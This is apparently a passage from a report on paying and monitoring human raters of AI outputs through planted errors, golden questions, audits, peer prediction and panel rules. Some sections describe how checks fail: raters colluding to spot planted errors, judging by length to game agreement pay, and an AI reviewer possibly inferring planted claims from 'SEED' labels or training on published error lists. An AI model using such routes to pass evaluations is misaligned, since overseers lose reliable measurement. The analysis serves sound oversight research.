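Yin and colleagues' solution is to replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a random share *ρ* of tasks, and pay a bonus *b* each time the worker corrects one. A worker chooses the effort at which

*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where *μ*(*b*) is the value of the bonus to the worker. The left side is what a little more effort earns in expected bonuses, and the right side is what it costs. The AI's natural error rate appears on neither side, so improving the AI does not weaken the incentive.

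In the simplest version, *q*(*e*) = *e*, *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2 and the worker is indifferent to risk, so the worker chooses effort equal to *ρ* × *b*, the share of tasks with planted errors times the bonus. An effort of 0.8 then requires a bonus of 16 if 5% of tasks contain planted errors, or 8 if 10% do. Planting more errors raises effort but leaves less time for real work. The paper's formula gives a best share of about 5.9% for an employer that uses the answers to estimate an average, pays a fixed fee of 1 per task and a bonus of 16, and can make planted errors at almost no cost.

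The raters in this report's example either check properly or not at all. If 5% of the items they see contain planted errors, checking pays when

0.05 × 0.8 × *b* ≥ $5, or *b* ≥ $125.

If one item in 20 is planted and a rater who checks everything catches 80% of the planted errors, a $125 bonus for each catch pays an average of $5 an item. That equals the cost of the check, so the bonus can replace the fee. The average stays at $5 whether the model errs 5% of the time or 0.5%, while the accuracy bonus rises from about $124 an output to $1,249. Because planted items must be checked too, each real output costs $5.26 to check, plus about $1.05 if a planted error costs $20 to make. Where a wrong approval does $10,000 of harm, checking would now be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.5%. The organisation would bear about $16 an output in bonuses, planting costs and missed errors, compared with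 $50 if nobody checked.

A rater's income varies a little with luck. Over 400 items with 20 planted errors, a rater who checks every item earns $2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $220. *Double or Nothing* (2014), which designs pay schemes around gold questions, assumes that workers care only about average pay. Its justification is that workers do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. Raters who spend ten minutes on each output see only two or three planted errors a day, so their earnings would take longer to settle.

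A bonus for catches alone would also pay a rater $6.25 an item for rejecting everything unread. The organisation can prevent this by also scoring raters on outputs it knows to be good. If these make up another 5% of the items and each false rejection costs the rater $125, rejecting everything earns nothing on average, the same as approving everything. At a bonus of exactly $125, checking also only breaks even, so the bonus should be slightly higher. With a bonus of $150, checking leaves the rater $1 an item better off, and the charge for a false rejection must exceed $130 for checking to pay more than rejecting everything. The organisation can deduct these charges from bonuses the rater has earned, so raters do not need savings to cover them.

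Yin and colleagues tested their method with simulated workers on protein data and on data from a survey after the 2020 US election. To estimate a quantity equally precisely, the method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. These savings depend heavily on workers responding to bonuses as the model predicts. In another simulation, workers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. The experiments show that the method uses a budget well if people respond to the bonus, but they don't measure how strongly real annotators would respond.

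### Pass marks and raters who aim just above them

An organisation may prefer to pay the same bonus to everyone who passes a test because this is easier to explain and administer. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this arrangement in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). The company estimates an annotator's commitment from *n* golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The annotator knows the rule and decides how hard to work.

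The longer a test is, the more precisely raters can judge how little they can do and still pass. If they worked equally hard whatever the test, the chance of failing a good rater would fall exponentially as questions were added. But suppose the organisation in the example raises the number of planted errors from 20 to 200 and keeps the pass mark at 60%. A rater can now check only 85% of outputs and pass more than 99% of the time. To prevent this, the organisation must move the pass mark closer to the 80% of planted errors that raters catch when they check everything, and then some of these raters will fail by bad luck.

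Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this behaviour, the variance of the test result falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) if the company wants to keep effort at the ideal level. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at the same rate, so going from 20 questions to 80 would cut it by a factor of about 2.4. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that pay that rises linearly with measured quality does better. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter, and no other kind of contract has a faster rate.

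This is a good argument for paying per catch, as Yin and colleagues propose, if the organisation can plant many errors. These rates describe what happens as *n* grows, so they do not show which contract is cheaper when *n* is only 20. They also depend on the assumption that annotators dislike risk. An annotator who is indifferent to risk needs very little testing, because the organisation can make up for a small sample with a larger bonus.

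### Which errors to plant

Liu and colleagues say that golden questions need certain answers, because otherwise a wrong answer may be an honest disagreement. The questions should also look like ordinary ones, so that annotators treat both alike. For comparisons between two AI answers, Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find the pairs where one answer is most clearly better. In the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most confident, it agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

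They then tried two kinds of golden question on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Some were realistic comparisons chosen in this way, and others simply told the annotator which option to select. For each kind, they compared annotators who answered every golden question correctly with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining work was larger when the golden questions were realistic. Realistic questions seem to identify good annotators better, but the comparison does not show that they make annotators work harder.

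Choosing the clearest cases may also make the test too easy. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) analysed records from a search company's crowdsourcing platform and found that good workers did much better than poor ones on hard tasks, but differed very little from them on easy tasks. Obvious planted errors would expose a rater who reads nothing, but a rater who skims might still catch them. The best planted error is probably hard to notice and easy to confirm, such as a figure, deep in a long summary, that plainly contradicts the source.

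*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a careful design, testing AI reviewers on one clean copy of each scientific paper, to measure false alarms, and three copies with planted errors. Each of the three contained one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error, with severity ranging from subtle to blatant across the copies. The study spread the 12 errors over three copies because real papers seldom contain so many, even though a single copy would have required fewer reviews.

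### Annotators who report preferences

*How Humans Help LLMs* studies how a company can monitor people who compare AI answers when many of the comparisons have no correct choice. Its model assumes that an annotator judges carefully on some share of the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. Because many choices are close, an expert who repeats the work will often disagree even with a careful annotator. On three of the four datasets, telling a fully careful annotator from a slightly careless one with reasonable reliability took at least 100 to 500 expert judgements, even under the best possible test. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If each annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the company would have to audit a few hundred per annotator, so it might do just as well to have the experts make the comparisons themselves.

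Liu and colleagues instead suggest giving the same annotator some comparisons twice and checking whether the choices match. Suppose a careful annotator makes the same choice 95% of the time. One who is careful on only 80% of comparisons and picks at random on the rest will repeat the choice 86% of the time. This method needs no experts, and differences in taste between annotators don't affect it. In their calculations, it beat the best possible expert audit over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the closest choices.

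The method works only if careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading either one. A rater who approves everything would also score perfectly, so the method can't detect unchecked approval.

### Giving the same output to two raters

An organisation that cannot tell whether a verdict is correct can compare two raters' votes on the same output. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, consider an auction website that hires people online to look for obscene images. About 5% of the images are obscene, viewing one costs a worker $0.02 of time, and a worker who looks always judges the image correctly. The website pays a worker only if a second worker gives the same verdict.

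If the second worker looks, the first can approve an image without looking and still match 95% of the time. Looking raises the chance of payment by only five percentage points, so the wage must be $0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40. The website has to pay two workers, so each image costs $0.80, or 40 times the cost of looking.

The website can save most of this by assigning images in bundles of ten and paying only if every verdict it compares matches. A worker who approves all ten without looking would match on all of them only 60% of the time, and the cost falls to just under $0.10 an image. The website then duplicates only some of the work, and the workers monitor each other without a supervisor. As the bundle grows, the cost per image approaches the $0.02 it costs a worker to look at one.

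The calculation depends on the other worker checking, because two workers who approve everything without checking also match every time. Bohren and Kravitz also assume that workers never miss anything. With a catch rate of 0.8, one diligent rater sometimes finds a fault that the other misses, so they disagree and neither gets paid.

Bundling can also reduce the cost of accuracy bonuses in this report's example. Suppose the organisation audits every vote but pays only if all 20 votes in a bundle are right. A full checker succeeds 82% of the time and a rater who never checks 36%, so a payment of about $218 a bundle is enough to make checking worthwhile. This averages about $8.90 an output, rather than $124. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, a bundle of 200 outputs keeps the cost at about $9. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' proof, which requires the same payment rule to sustain effort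 at every error rate, because here the organisation lengthens the bundle as the model improves. However, a diligent rater would go unpaid for 18% of these bundles, each of which takes over four days, and the organisation would still have to pay for every audit. Planted errors achieve the same result with less risk to the rater.

### Rewarding a good record with lighter work

Organisations that employ the same raters for years can also use those raters' records. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models an employee on a fixed wage, such as a visa officer, who must work to find out whether each case meets the rules and who also favours one decision. The employer can pay for an audit that reveals whether the employee did the work and what they learned, lighten the workload, or dismiss the employee.

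In the equilibrium that is best for the employer, each audit that confirms good work makes later audits less likely. Eventually the employer lets the employee skip the work in some periods on full pay. This benefits the employer no matter how cheap audits are. The prospect of easier work makes the job more valuable, so the employee has more to lose from dismissal and the employer can audit less in every period before the reward. The employer saves more on audits than it loses from some careless decisions at the end.

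An employer may dismiss an employee with a strong bias after a run of unaudited decisions in the direction the employee favours, even if the employee made them all properly. The threat of dismissal keeps the employee honest when audits are rare.

The model applies only partly to raters. It assumes that the employee leans towards the less common verdict, which is rejection when the AI model being rated is good, but people usually worry that raters approve too much. It also assumes that the employer can audit whether the work was done, which few organisations can do. An organisation that pays raters for catching planted errors cannot plant fewer for those with good records without raising the bonus. If it plants errors in 2.5% of their items, it must double the bonus to $250 to keep them checking.

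### How planted errors fail

A bonus for catching planted errors gives raters no reason to check outputs that they can tell contain no planted errors. Yin and colleagues show that a worker's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely the worker thinks it is to contain a planted error. In their model, the worker makes some effort as long as this estimate is above zero. In a simulation where workers put the chance at 80% of its true value, the method still outperformed the alternatives.

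The example leaves less room for error because its raters either do the whole check or skip it. A rater who thinks that only 4% of the items contain planted errors expects $4 from a $5 check and stops checking. If half the planted errors are obvious at a glance, raters collect bonuses on those without doing any work, and planted errors make up only about 2.6% of the remaining items. The bonus must then rise to about $244, and the cost to about $11 an item, more than twice as much as before. Yin and colleagues say the safest way to avoid this is to plant the AI's own past mistakes, which people have already corrected, because nothing distinguishes them from new ones. But this requires a stock of old mistakes, which grows slowly if the model is good. Altering good outputs is easier but can leave traces.

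Planted errors given to an AI rater can carry very obvious signs that they were planted. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which tests AI code review, the fabricated claims had identifiers that began with "SEED". A simple program would ignore the word, but a language model could infer from it that the claims were fake. The fabricated claims were also grouped at the end of the list.

Planted errors can differ from the model's real mistakes even when raters cannot tell that they were planted. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines automatic checks on answers that an AI system draws from a database. The checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70–90% of the answers containing each kind of planted error. These figures overstate how well the checks detected the errors, because the system already withheld more than a third of the answers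 before errors were planted. When the mistakes were the system's own, the overall score withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers. If raters in the example caught 80% of planted errors but only 44% of real ones, an organisation that expected ten wrong approvals per 1,000 outputs would get 28. Checking would still be worth more than it cost, but the organisation would badly underestimate the remaining harm.

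Raters may be especially likely to miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. An organisation that plants only wrong statements would not find out that its raters miss omissions.

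Raters can also work together to identify planted errors. Checco, Bates and Demartini point out in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that a company has only a limited set of gold questions, which colluding workers can exploit. Suppose 100 raters each see 20 planted errors from a pool of 50. Each planted error then reaches 40 raters on average, while an ordinary output may reach only one, so raters can pick out the planted errors by counting how many of them saw each output. Checco and colleagues later built a system that does this with a browser plug-in and a shared server. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* reports that the system still worked against several forms of randomisation and automatic generation of gold questions.

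However, the workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the questions it flagged without neglecting the rest, so the overall quality of their work rose. These workers may have been unusually conscientious. A rater who could save ten minutes by neglecting each unflagged output would have a much stronger reason to do so. Using each planted error only once would remove the pattern, but it would require making many more errors.

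Secrecy also conflicts with feedback, since telling raters which planted errors they missed can correct excessive trust in the model. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested gold questions that workers could see, in tasks such as marking objects in images. Testing workers both before and during the job kept quality higher than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. An organisation can probably get much of this benefit by revealing planted errors after the vote and then retiring them, so that raters can describe them to colleagues without doing damage.

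Finally, planted errors can end up in the data the organisation wants to protect. Suppose it collects approved outputs to train a model. At an error rate of 0.5%, full checkers wrongly approve about one natural error for every 1,000 real outputs, but they also approve about ten of the 53 planted errors that accompany them. If the organisation forgets to remove these, most of the bad examples in its training data will be ones it planted itself. Yin and colleagues' estimator excludes the answers on planted tasks and gives the others more weight to compensate. An organisation can do the same only if it keeps a reliable record of what it planted, stored where raters cannot see it. Publishing planted errors also makes them less useful for testing AI reviewers. Litvak has released the altered papers and the list of errors so that others can build on them, but a future AI reviewer may train on that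 list and then score well without having learned to check.

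## Paying for agreement when the right answer is unknown

Audits and planted errors both require somebody to know whether an output is good, and sometimes nobody knows, or nobody finds out in time. *Appointed learning for the common good*, which studies the pay of expert committees, points out that the truth may emerge long after payment is due, or never, since finding it was the committee's job. The organisation can still pay raters for agreeing with each other, as the auction website does in Bohren and Kravitz's model, but this is a poor substitute for paying for the truth when most outputs are good.

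### Matching another rater

Suppose the organisation in the example shows each output to two raters and pays them only if their votes match. If both check, they disagree only when the output is bad and exactly one finds the fault, which happens with probability 0.05 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016. They therefore agree on 98.4% of outputs, while two raters who approve everything agree on 100%.

A rater whose partner checks still has some reason to check, because checking raises the chance of matching the partner's vote from 96% for an unread approval to 98.4%. Checking an output costs the rater $5, so the payment for a match must be at least $5 / 0.024, or about $208, to cover it. At that payment, two raters who check each earn an average of $205 per output, or $200 after the cost of checking, while two who approve everything each earn the full $208.

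Both arrangements are Nash equilibria because neither rater gains by changing their behaviour alone. If your partner approves everything, checking costs you $5 and lowers your chance of a match. Economists call this second equilibrium uninformative because the votes carry no information about the outputs.

In general, checking changes the chance of matching a partner who checks by *p* × *d* × (2*d* − 1), so it lowers that chance when the catch rate *d* is below one half. In that case, the partner has probably missed any fault the rater finds, and the rater does better to approve the output anyway.

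### Rewarding the majority and fining the minority

With a larger panel, the organisation can reward raters for voting with the majority. If many independent raters check, the majority is almost always right, so the smallest effective reward falls to $125, the same as the accuracy bonus. The organisation saves the cost of audits but has to pay each rater about $124 per output.

a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards* analyses the same idea for blockchain projects, whose members vote on decisions. a16z crypto belongs to an investment firm, but the analysis is by two academics, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago and Andrew Hall of Stanford. In their model, everyone initially believes that option A is right with probability *q*, which is above one half. A voter who spends *k* on information learns the right answer for certain. If the others do this, a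 voter who simply guesses A will match the majority with probability *q*. The reward *P* must therefore satisfy

*P* − *k* ≥ *q* × *P*, or *P* ≥ *k* / (1 − *q*).

In their example, a project wants votes from three of its five members, two of them informed, and the probability *q* is 0.6. The project does not know what information costs each member, and members would exaggerate if it paid what they claimed. It therefore bases the reward on the cost to the next-cheapest member, $11, which gives $11 / 0.4 = $27.50 for each informed voter. It must also pay the uninformed voter $16.50, or that voter would pose as informed and guess. The project pays $71.50 in total for votes and information that cost the members $23, and no cheaper reward for voting with the majority would work.

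The reward grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. Bueno de Mesquita and Hall conclude that buying informed votes is probably feasible only when the right choice is quite uncertain. For a rater of a good model, the right choice is usually fairly certain. When 95% of outputs are good, the formula gives a reward of 20 times the cost of a check, and when 99.5% are good, 200 times. Even with these rewards, the uninformative equilibrium remains. The analysis assumes that votes stay hidden until everyone has voted, since later voters could otherwise copy the majority.

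An organisation could instead fine raters who vote against the majority, which blockchain projects call slashing. A rater's choice depends only on the difference in pay between agreeing and disagreeing, so with two raters a $208 fine for a mismatch gives the same incentive as a $208 reward for a match. The fine costs much less, since a diligent rater with a diligent partner expects to lose only $3.33 per output. However, it can punish the wrong rater. Raters in the example never reject a good output, so they disagree only when one finds a fault that another misses. If only one member of a panel of three checks, that member pays the fine each time they find a fault.

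### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a more careful scheme called peer prediction. The organisation converts a rater's vote into a forecast of another rater's vote and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, a rejection implies an 80% chance that a diligent partner also rejects the output, while an approval implies a chance of about 0.8%. Because the forecast allows for the partner's misses, a rater who has found a fault gets the best expected score by rejecting, even if the catch rate is below one half.

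The organisation must know the error rate and the catch rate to calculate these forecasts. Raters can also do well if they all approve everything, because each approval is treated as a forecast that the partner will almost certainly approve, and the partner always does. As *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes, early schemes had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty.

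Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a correction that needs no such knowledge. They reward two raters for agreeing on the same output, but subtract the agreement to be expected by chance. They estimate this from how often each rater approves other outputs, using different outputs for each of them. The score is therefore

agreement on the same output − expected agreement on different outputs.

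Two raters who approve everything always agree, whether they are voting on the same output or on different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If each instead rejects a random 4% of outputs, they agree 92.32% of the time in both cases and also score 0. Two raters who check the outputs, and also approve 96% of them, still agree 92.32% of the time on different outputs but 98.4% of the time on the same one, so they score 0.984 − 0.9232 = 0.0608.

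The general formula follows from how often both raters reject. Two raters who check both reject an output with probability *p* × *d*². If their votes were unrelated, this would happen with probability (*p* × *d*)². The difference is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². Approvals also coincide more often than chance by the same amount, so the score is

2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*².

A rater who stops checking scores 0, so each unit of score must be worth at least $5 / 0.0608, or about $82. As errors become rarer, the score from checking shrinks, so each unit must be worth more. The table shows the result when the organisation estimates chance agreement from many outputs.

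| Error rate | Score for checking | Smallest value of a unit | Pay for a match | Charge for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0608 | $82 | $6.32 | $76 |
| 1% | 0.0127 | $395 | $6.26 | $388 |
| 0.5% | 0.0064 | $785 | $6.26 | $779 |

A rater who checks earns $5 an output on average in every row, but the amount lost when the partner disagrees grows from one row to the next. If the organisation cannot take money from raters, it can add one unit to every payment, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest. Each rater then costs about $87 an output at an error rate of 5% and $790 at 0.5%. Like the accuracy bonus, agreement pay is therefore expensive mainly because raters have nothing to forfeit.

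Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that checking and voting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. But other equilibria exist. A rater whose partner approves everything scores 0 even after checking, and is $5 worse off. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that honest checking becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each output has any chance of going to a trusted rater who reports truthfully. But a small chance requires large payments. If the partner is a trusted rater 10% of the time and otherwise approves everything, a unit must be worth about $822 to make checking worthwhile.

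*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that a dishonest equilibrium in this scheme pays exactly as much as honesty. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of schemes has the same limit, because raters can agree to swap the labels, rejecting outputs they find good and approving outputs they find bad. This is unlikely to be a problem for an organisation that rates mostly good outputs, because the raters would still have to do all the checks and anyone would notice if they rejected 96% of the outputs.

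### Cheap signals that raters share

A more practical problem arises when raters can agree on something other than quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length, formatting and approximate number of grammatical errors at a glance. These features may have little to do with quality, but students can base their grades on them and still agree with each other.

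Suppose both raters in the example reject the longest 4% of outputs and approve the rest without reading any. They always agree on the same output, and their expected agreement on different outputs is 0.9232, so they score 1 − 0.9232 = 0.0768. At $82 a unit, each earns $6.32 an output for no work, while a rater who checks earns $5 for $5 worth of work. Their approval rate would not expose them, because it matches that of diligent raters. If they rejected every output longer than the median, each would earn about $41 an output, but the organisation would soon notice that they were rejecting half the outputs.

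The raters don't need to discuss this beforehand, because anyone who suspects that the others judge by length earns more by doing the same. They could also agree by judging tone, or by pasting the output into the same AI tool and copying its verdict, right or wrong.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee that checking pays best if it uses only the raters' reports and must work without knowledge of how their information is distributed. Suppose raters can observe two things about each output, and the scheme could elicit honest reports of either one. Nothing in the reports shows which of the two the organisation wants. If the scheme pays more for reports of the first, it rewards the wrong reports in any setting where the organisation wants the second. If both pay equally but only the second takes effort to observe, raters are better off reporting the first. Checking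 may still pay best in some settings.

### Comparing a few votes with a trusted reviewer

An organisation can break the tie by sometimes comparing a rater's vote with that of a trusted reviewer. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of paying for the votes that the reviewer does not examine. The first pays a constant amount, and the second pays for agreement with other raters. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every applicable scheme they know of, the second needs at least as many reviews as the first, even though it has more information to use.

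In the example, suppose a trusted reviewer, who also catches 80% of faults, examines 10% of outputs, and the organisation applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's score to votes on those outputs at $822 a unit. If pay for the other 90% is constant, checking is worth $5 to a rater whatever the other raters do. If the organisation also pays $822 a unit for agreement between raters on that 90%, raters who all reject the longest 4% of outputs without checking earn about $57 an output, while raters who all check earn about $45 after the cost of the checks. The reviewer would have to examine about 29% of outputs for raters to earn more by all checking, and about 60% for one rater to earn more by checking while the others still judged by length.

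Dasgupta and Ghosh take the opposite view of random checks, calling them very wasteful at the scale needed to give the right incentives. The disagreement depends largely on whether raters share a signal that takes little effort to observe. Without one, paying for agreement can sustain honest checking with no trusted reviews, provided raters expect each other to check. Gao and colleagues also ignore the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for wages.

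Agreement pay is also more expensive in the example. A second rater's check adds $5 to every output, while auditing one output in ten at $20 an audit adds an average of $2. Agreement pay saves money only if the organisation wants several votes anyway, or if an audit is much more expensive than an ordinary check.

### Whether people coordinate in practice

Equilibria that exist in theory may be hard for real people to find. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with an online game about Halloween. Each player privately saw one of two kinds of candy, then claimed to have received one or the other. Players could lie, and their pay depended on how their claims compared with the other players' claims. The 1,988 participants played 861 games, most of them 20 rounds long.

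In one version, players earned $0.91 on average if everyone told the truth and $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's. By the end, players had settled on all claiming M&M's in about 46% of games and on the truth in about 5%. Another version paid $0.50 on average when everyone was truthful and only $0.15 when everyone made the same claim. Uniform claims became very rare, but players didn't settle on the truth in any game. When other players received $0.90 per round whatever they claimed, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

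These results are stronger evidence against simple agreement pay than for flat pay. Players could see their candy without effort, whereas a rater has to spend ten minutes to learn anything, and flat pay gives no reason to do so. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour, but that effort also makes an uninformative equilibrium more attractive. Players also had the same partners in each round and could see a summary of their past claims, so they could learn to coordinate more easily than raters who never see each other's votes. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* adds that nobody told the players about the truthful equilibrium, although a real organisation would have good reason to tell its raters.

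Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested whether participants would choose to receive a costly signal about a yes-or-no question whose answer nobody could verify. Participants then bet on whether the share of "yes" answers would be higher or lower than people had expected beforehand. In the first of two experiments, the bets motivated participants to acquire the signal. This choice is closer to a rater's than the one in the Halloween game, and the result suggests that some forms of agreement pay can produce effort. The result does not show what happens when participants can also see a free signal.

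Other evidence is mixed. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey of psychologists that used the Bayesian truth serum, a related scheme that asks people for their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's. Psychologists surveyed this way admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, finds a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts unconvincing. The average error in every group was worse than random guessing would produce, so the trial provides little evidence about which kind of pay works best.

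### Flat pay, piece rates and bonuses

Experiments with more ordinary kinds of pay suggest that how much people are paid matters less than what the pay depends on. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that online workers did more tasks when each one paid more, but did not do them better. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on only some tasks. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, and more effort had to produce better work.

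Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared financial and social incentives for online workers who analysed the content of a website. Workers were more accurate when a scheme combined financial incentives with a prompt to think about how their peers would answer. Most other schemes had weak effects. This is some of the best evidence for agreement pay, although the prompt may have helped by making workers think harder.

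### Feedback for training models

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), apply these ideas to the comparisons used in RLHF. In their model, annotators choose both how much effort to put in and whether to report honestly, and the assumptions are the same ones developers make when training reward models. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and list three properties it should have. One of these, judging by its name, would prevent uninformed voting from being an equilibrium.

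That aim is ambitious, because uninformative equilibria are generally unavoidable when the organisation compares reports only with each other. Manyika and colleagues "hope to prove" that their scheme has all three properties, so it is still an untested research proposal. Annotators might also agree by always preferring the longer answer, and the reward model would then learn to favour length.

An organisation might also want to score raters' written reasons. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues use language models to extend peer prediction from ratings and multiple-choice answers to written reviews. This could make it harder for raters to earn money by all approving outputs without giving reasons. However, they could still write similar comments about an output's tone or formatting, particularly if they asked the same AI tool to draft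 them.

### Peer prediction for AI judges

Developers can use agreement scores to train AI raters as well as to pay people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen apply peer prediction to language models when no reliable judge is available, because models can learn to exploit a weak one. They prove that if training rewards models by their peer-prediction scores, the best policy at equilibrium is to answer honestly and informatively. Their experiments, on models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, suggest that the scores distinguish better models from worse ones and resist deception. But training may not reach the honest equilibrium, just as human raters may not.

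Chen and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* by proving that, in their setting, the models' behaviour converges to a truthful equilibrium. They also report large gains in factual accuracy on several benchmarks without fine-tuning the models. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* uses a similar score to filter sources. The system breaks a draft summary into claims, works out each source's position on every claim, and rewards sources for informative agreement. It then removes unreliable sources and rewrites the summary.

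*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to train several models at once. The models answer a question in turn, and their combined final answer becomes the training target. This can help because the combined answer is often more reliable than any single one. But if the models share a mistake, training towards the combined answer would reinforce it. A developer can measure this damage on a benchmark with known answers, but not on questions whose answers are unknown, which are the ones for which it most needs agreement scores.

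## Choosing the panel's size and voting rule

To catch more faults, an organisation can show each output to more than one rater. If each rater checks everything and independently misses 20% of bad outputs, 4% get past two raters and 0.8% get past three. But a rater on a panel can leave the checking to the others, and under some arrangements a panel of eight lets through more bad outputs than one rater working alone.

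### When a vote makes a difference

A rater's vote is pivotal if the panel would have decided differently had the rater voted the other way. If one rejection is enough to block an output, a rater's rejection is pivotal only if every other rater approves. If a panel of three decides by majority, a rater's vote is pivotal only if the other two disagree with each other.

How the organisation assigns blame determines whether raters care if their vote is pivotal, meaning that it would change the panel's decision. Under shared liability, every member pays a penalty if the panel approves a bad output and an audit exposes it, and nobody pays if the panel blocks the output. Checking then saves a rater money only if their vote is pivotal. Under individual scoring, each rater pays a penalty for their own wrong approvals, whatever the panel decides.

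Shared liability is easier to run because the organisation only needs to record the panel's decision. It can also arise without anyone choosing it, such as when a contractor supplies a team of raters and cuts the whole team's bonus after a complaint.

### Shared liability when one rejection blocks the output

Suppose any of *n* raters can block an output, and each of them pays *F* if the panel approves a bad one and an audit exposes it. The organisation also charges enough for false rejections that nobody rejects outputs unread. A check saves a rater the penalty only if the output is bad, the rater finds the fault, an audit would have exposed it, and every other rater approves. If each of the others checks with probability *x*, each lets a bad output through with probability 1 − *d* × *x*. The check is therefore worth

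*p* × *d* × *a* × *F* × (1 − *d* × *x*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If this is more than *c*, raters have a reason to check more often, which makes each other's checks less valuable. If it is less than *c*, they have a reason to check less. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all raters behave alike, they settle at the *x* for which

*p* × *d* × *a* × *F* × (1 − *d* × *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*,

unless a check is still worth its cost when everyone always checks.

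With a penalty of $5,000, four times the smallest one that makes a lone rater check, the first four terms multiply to $20. A check costs $5, so raters are willing to check some outputs and skip others only if their colleagues would together let a bad output through one time in four. The last column of the table adds the cost of the checks to the harm from wrong approvals, at $1,000 per wrong approval.

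| Raters | Share of outputs each one checks | Bad outputs that get past the panel | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | $15.00 |
| 2 | 94% | 6.3% | $12.50 |
| 3 | 63% | 12.5% | $15.63 |
| 5 | 37% | 17.7% | $17.99 |
| 8 | 22% | 20.5% | $19.24 |
| Very many | Almost none | 25% | $21.16 |

Adding a second rater helps a lot, but adding a third undoes much of the benefit, and panels of eight or more do worse than a single rater. Whatever the panel's size, any one rater's colleagues let through a quarter of bad outputs. The remaining rater catches three-quarters of these in a panel of two, but hardly ever checks in a very large panel, so nearly the whole quarter gets through.

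A very large panel carries out about 1.7 checks per output on average, almost as many as the 1.9 for a panel of two. But nobody coordinates these checks, so some outputs are read by several raters and about 18% are read by none. A rota naming two raters for each output would avoid this, because those two could not rely on other raters to check it.

A higher penalty also helps, but the penalty needed soon becomes impractical as the panel grows. Two raters will both check everything if the penalty is at least $6,250. Three raters require $31,250, and each further rater multiplies the amount by five, because each rater's check matters only when everyone else has missed the fault.

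These figures assume that every member pays the full penalty. If the panel splits a single $5,000 penalty, two raters pay $2,500 each and let through 25% of bad outputs, which is worse than one rater facing the full penalty. Three raters let through 65%. With four, each share is $1,250, and in the symmetric equilibrium nobody checks.

### Shared liability under majority rule

In the example, raters never reject a good output, so giving each of them a veto does no harm. Real raters sometimes do. If each of three raters wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, a veto blocks nearly 6% of them, while majority rule blocks about 0.1%. An organisation that can't accept losing that many good outputs may therefore prefer majority rule.

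Majority rule creates a problem when raters share liability. Suppose two members of a three-member panel approve everything unread. If the third spends $5 to check an output, finds a fault and rejects it, the panel still approves it by two votes to one, and all three pay the penalty if an audit exposes the mistake. The third rater gains nothing by checking, so it is an equilibrium for all three to approve without checking, however large the penalty. The same is true of every larger panel that decides by majority.

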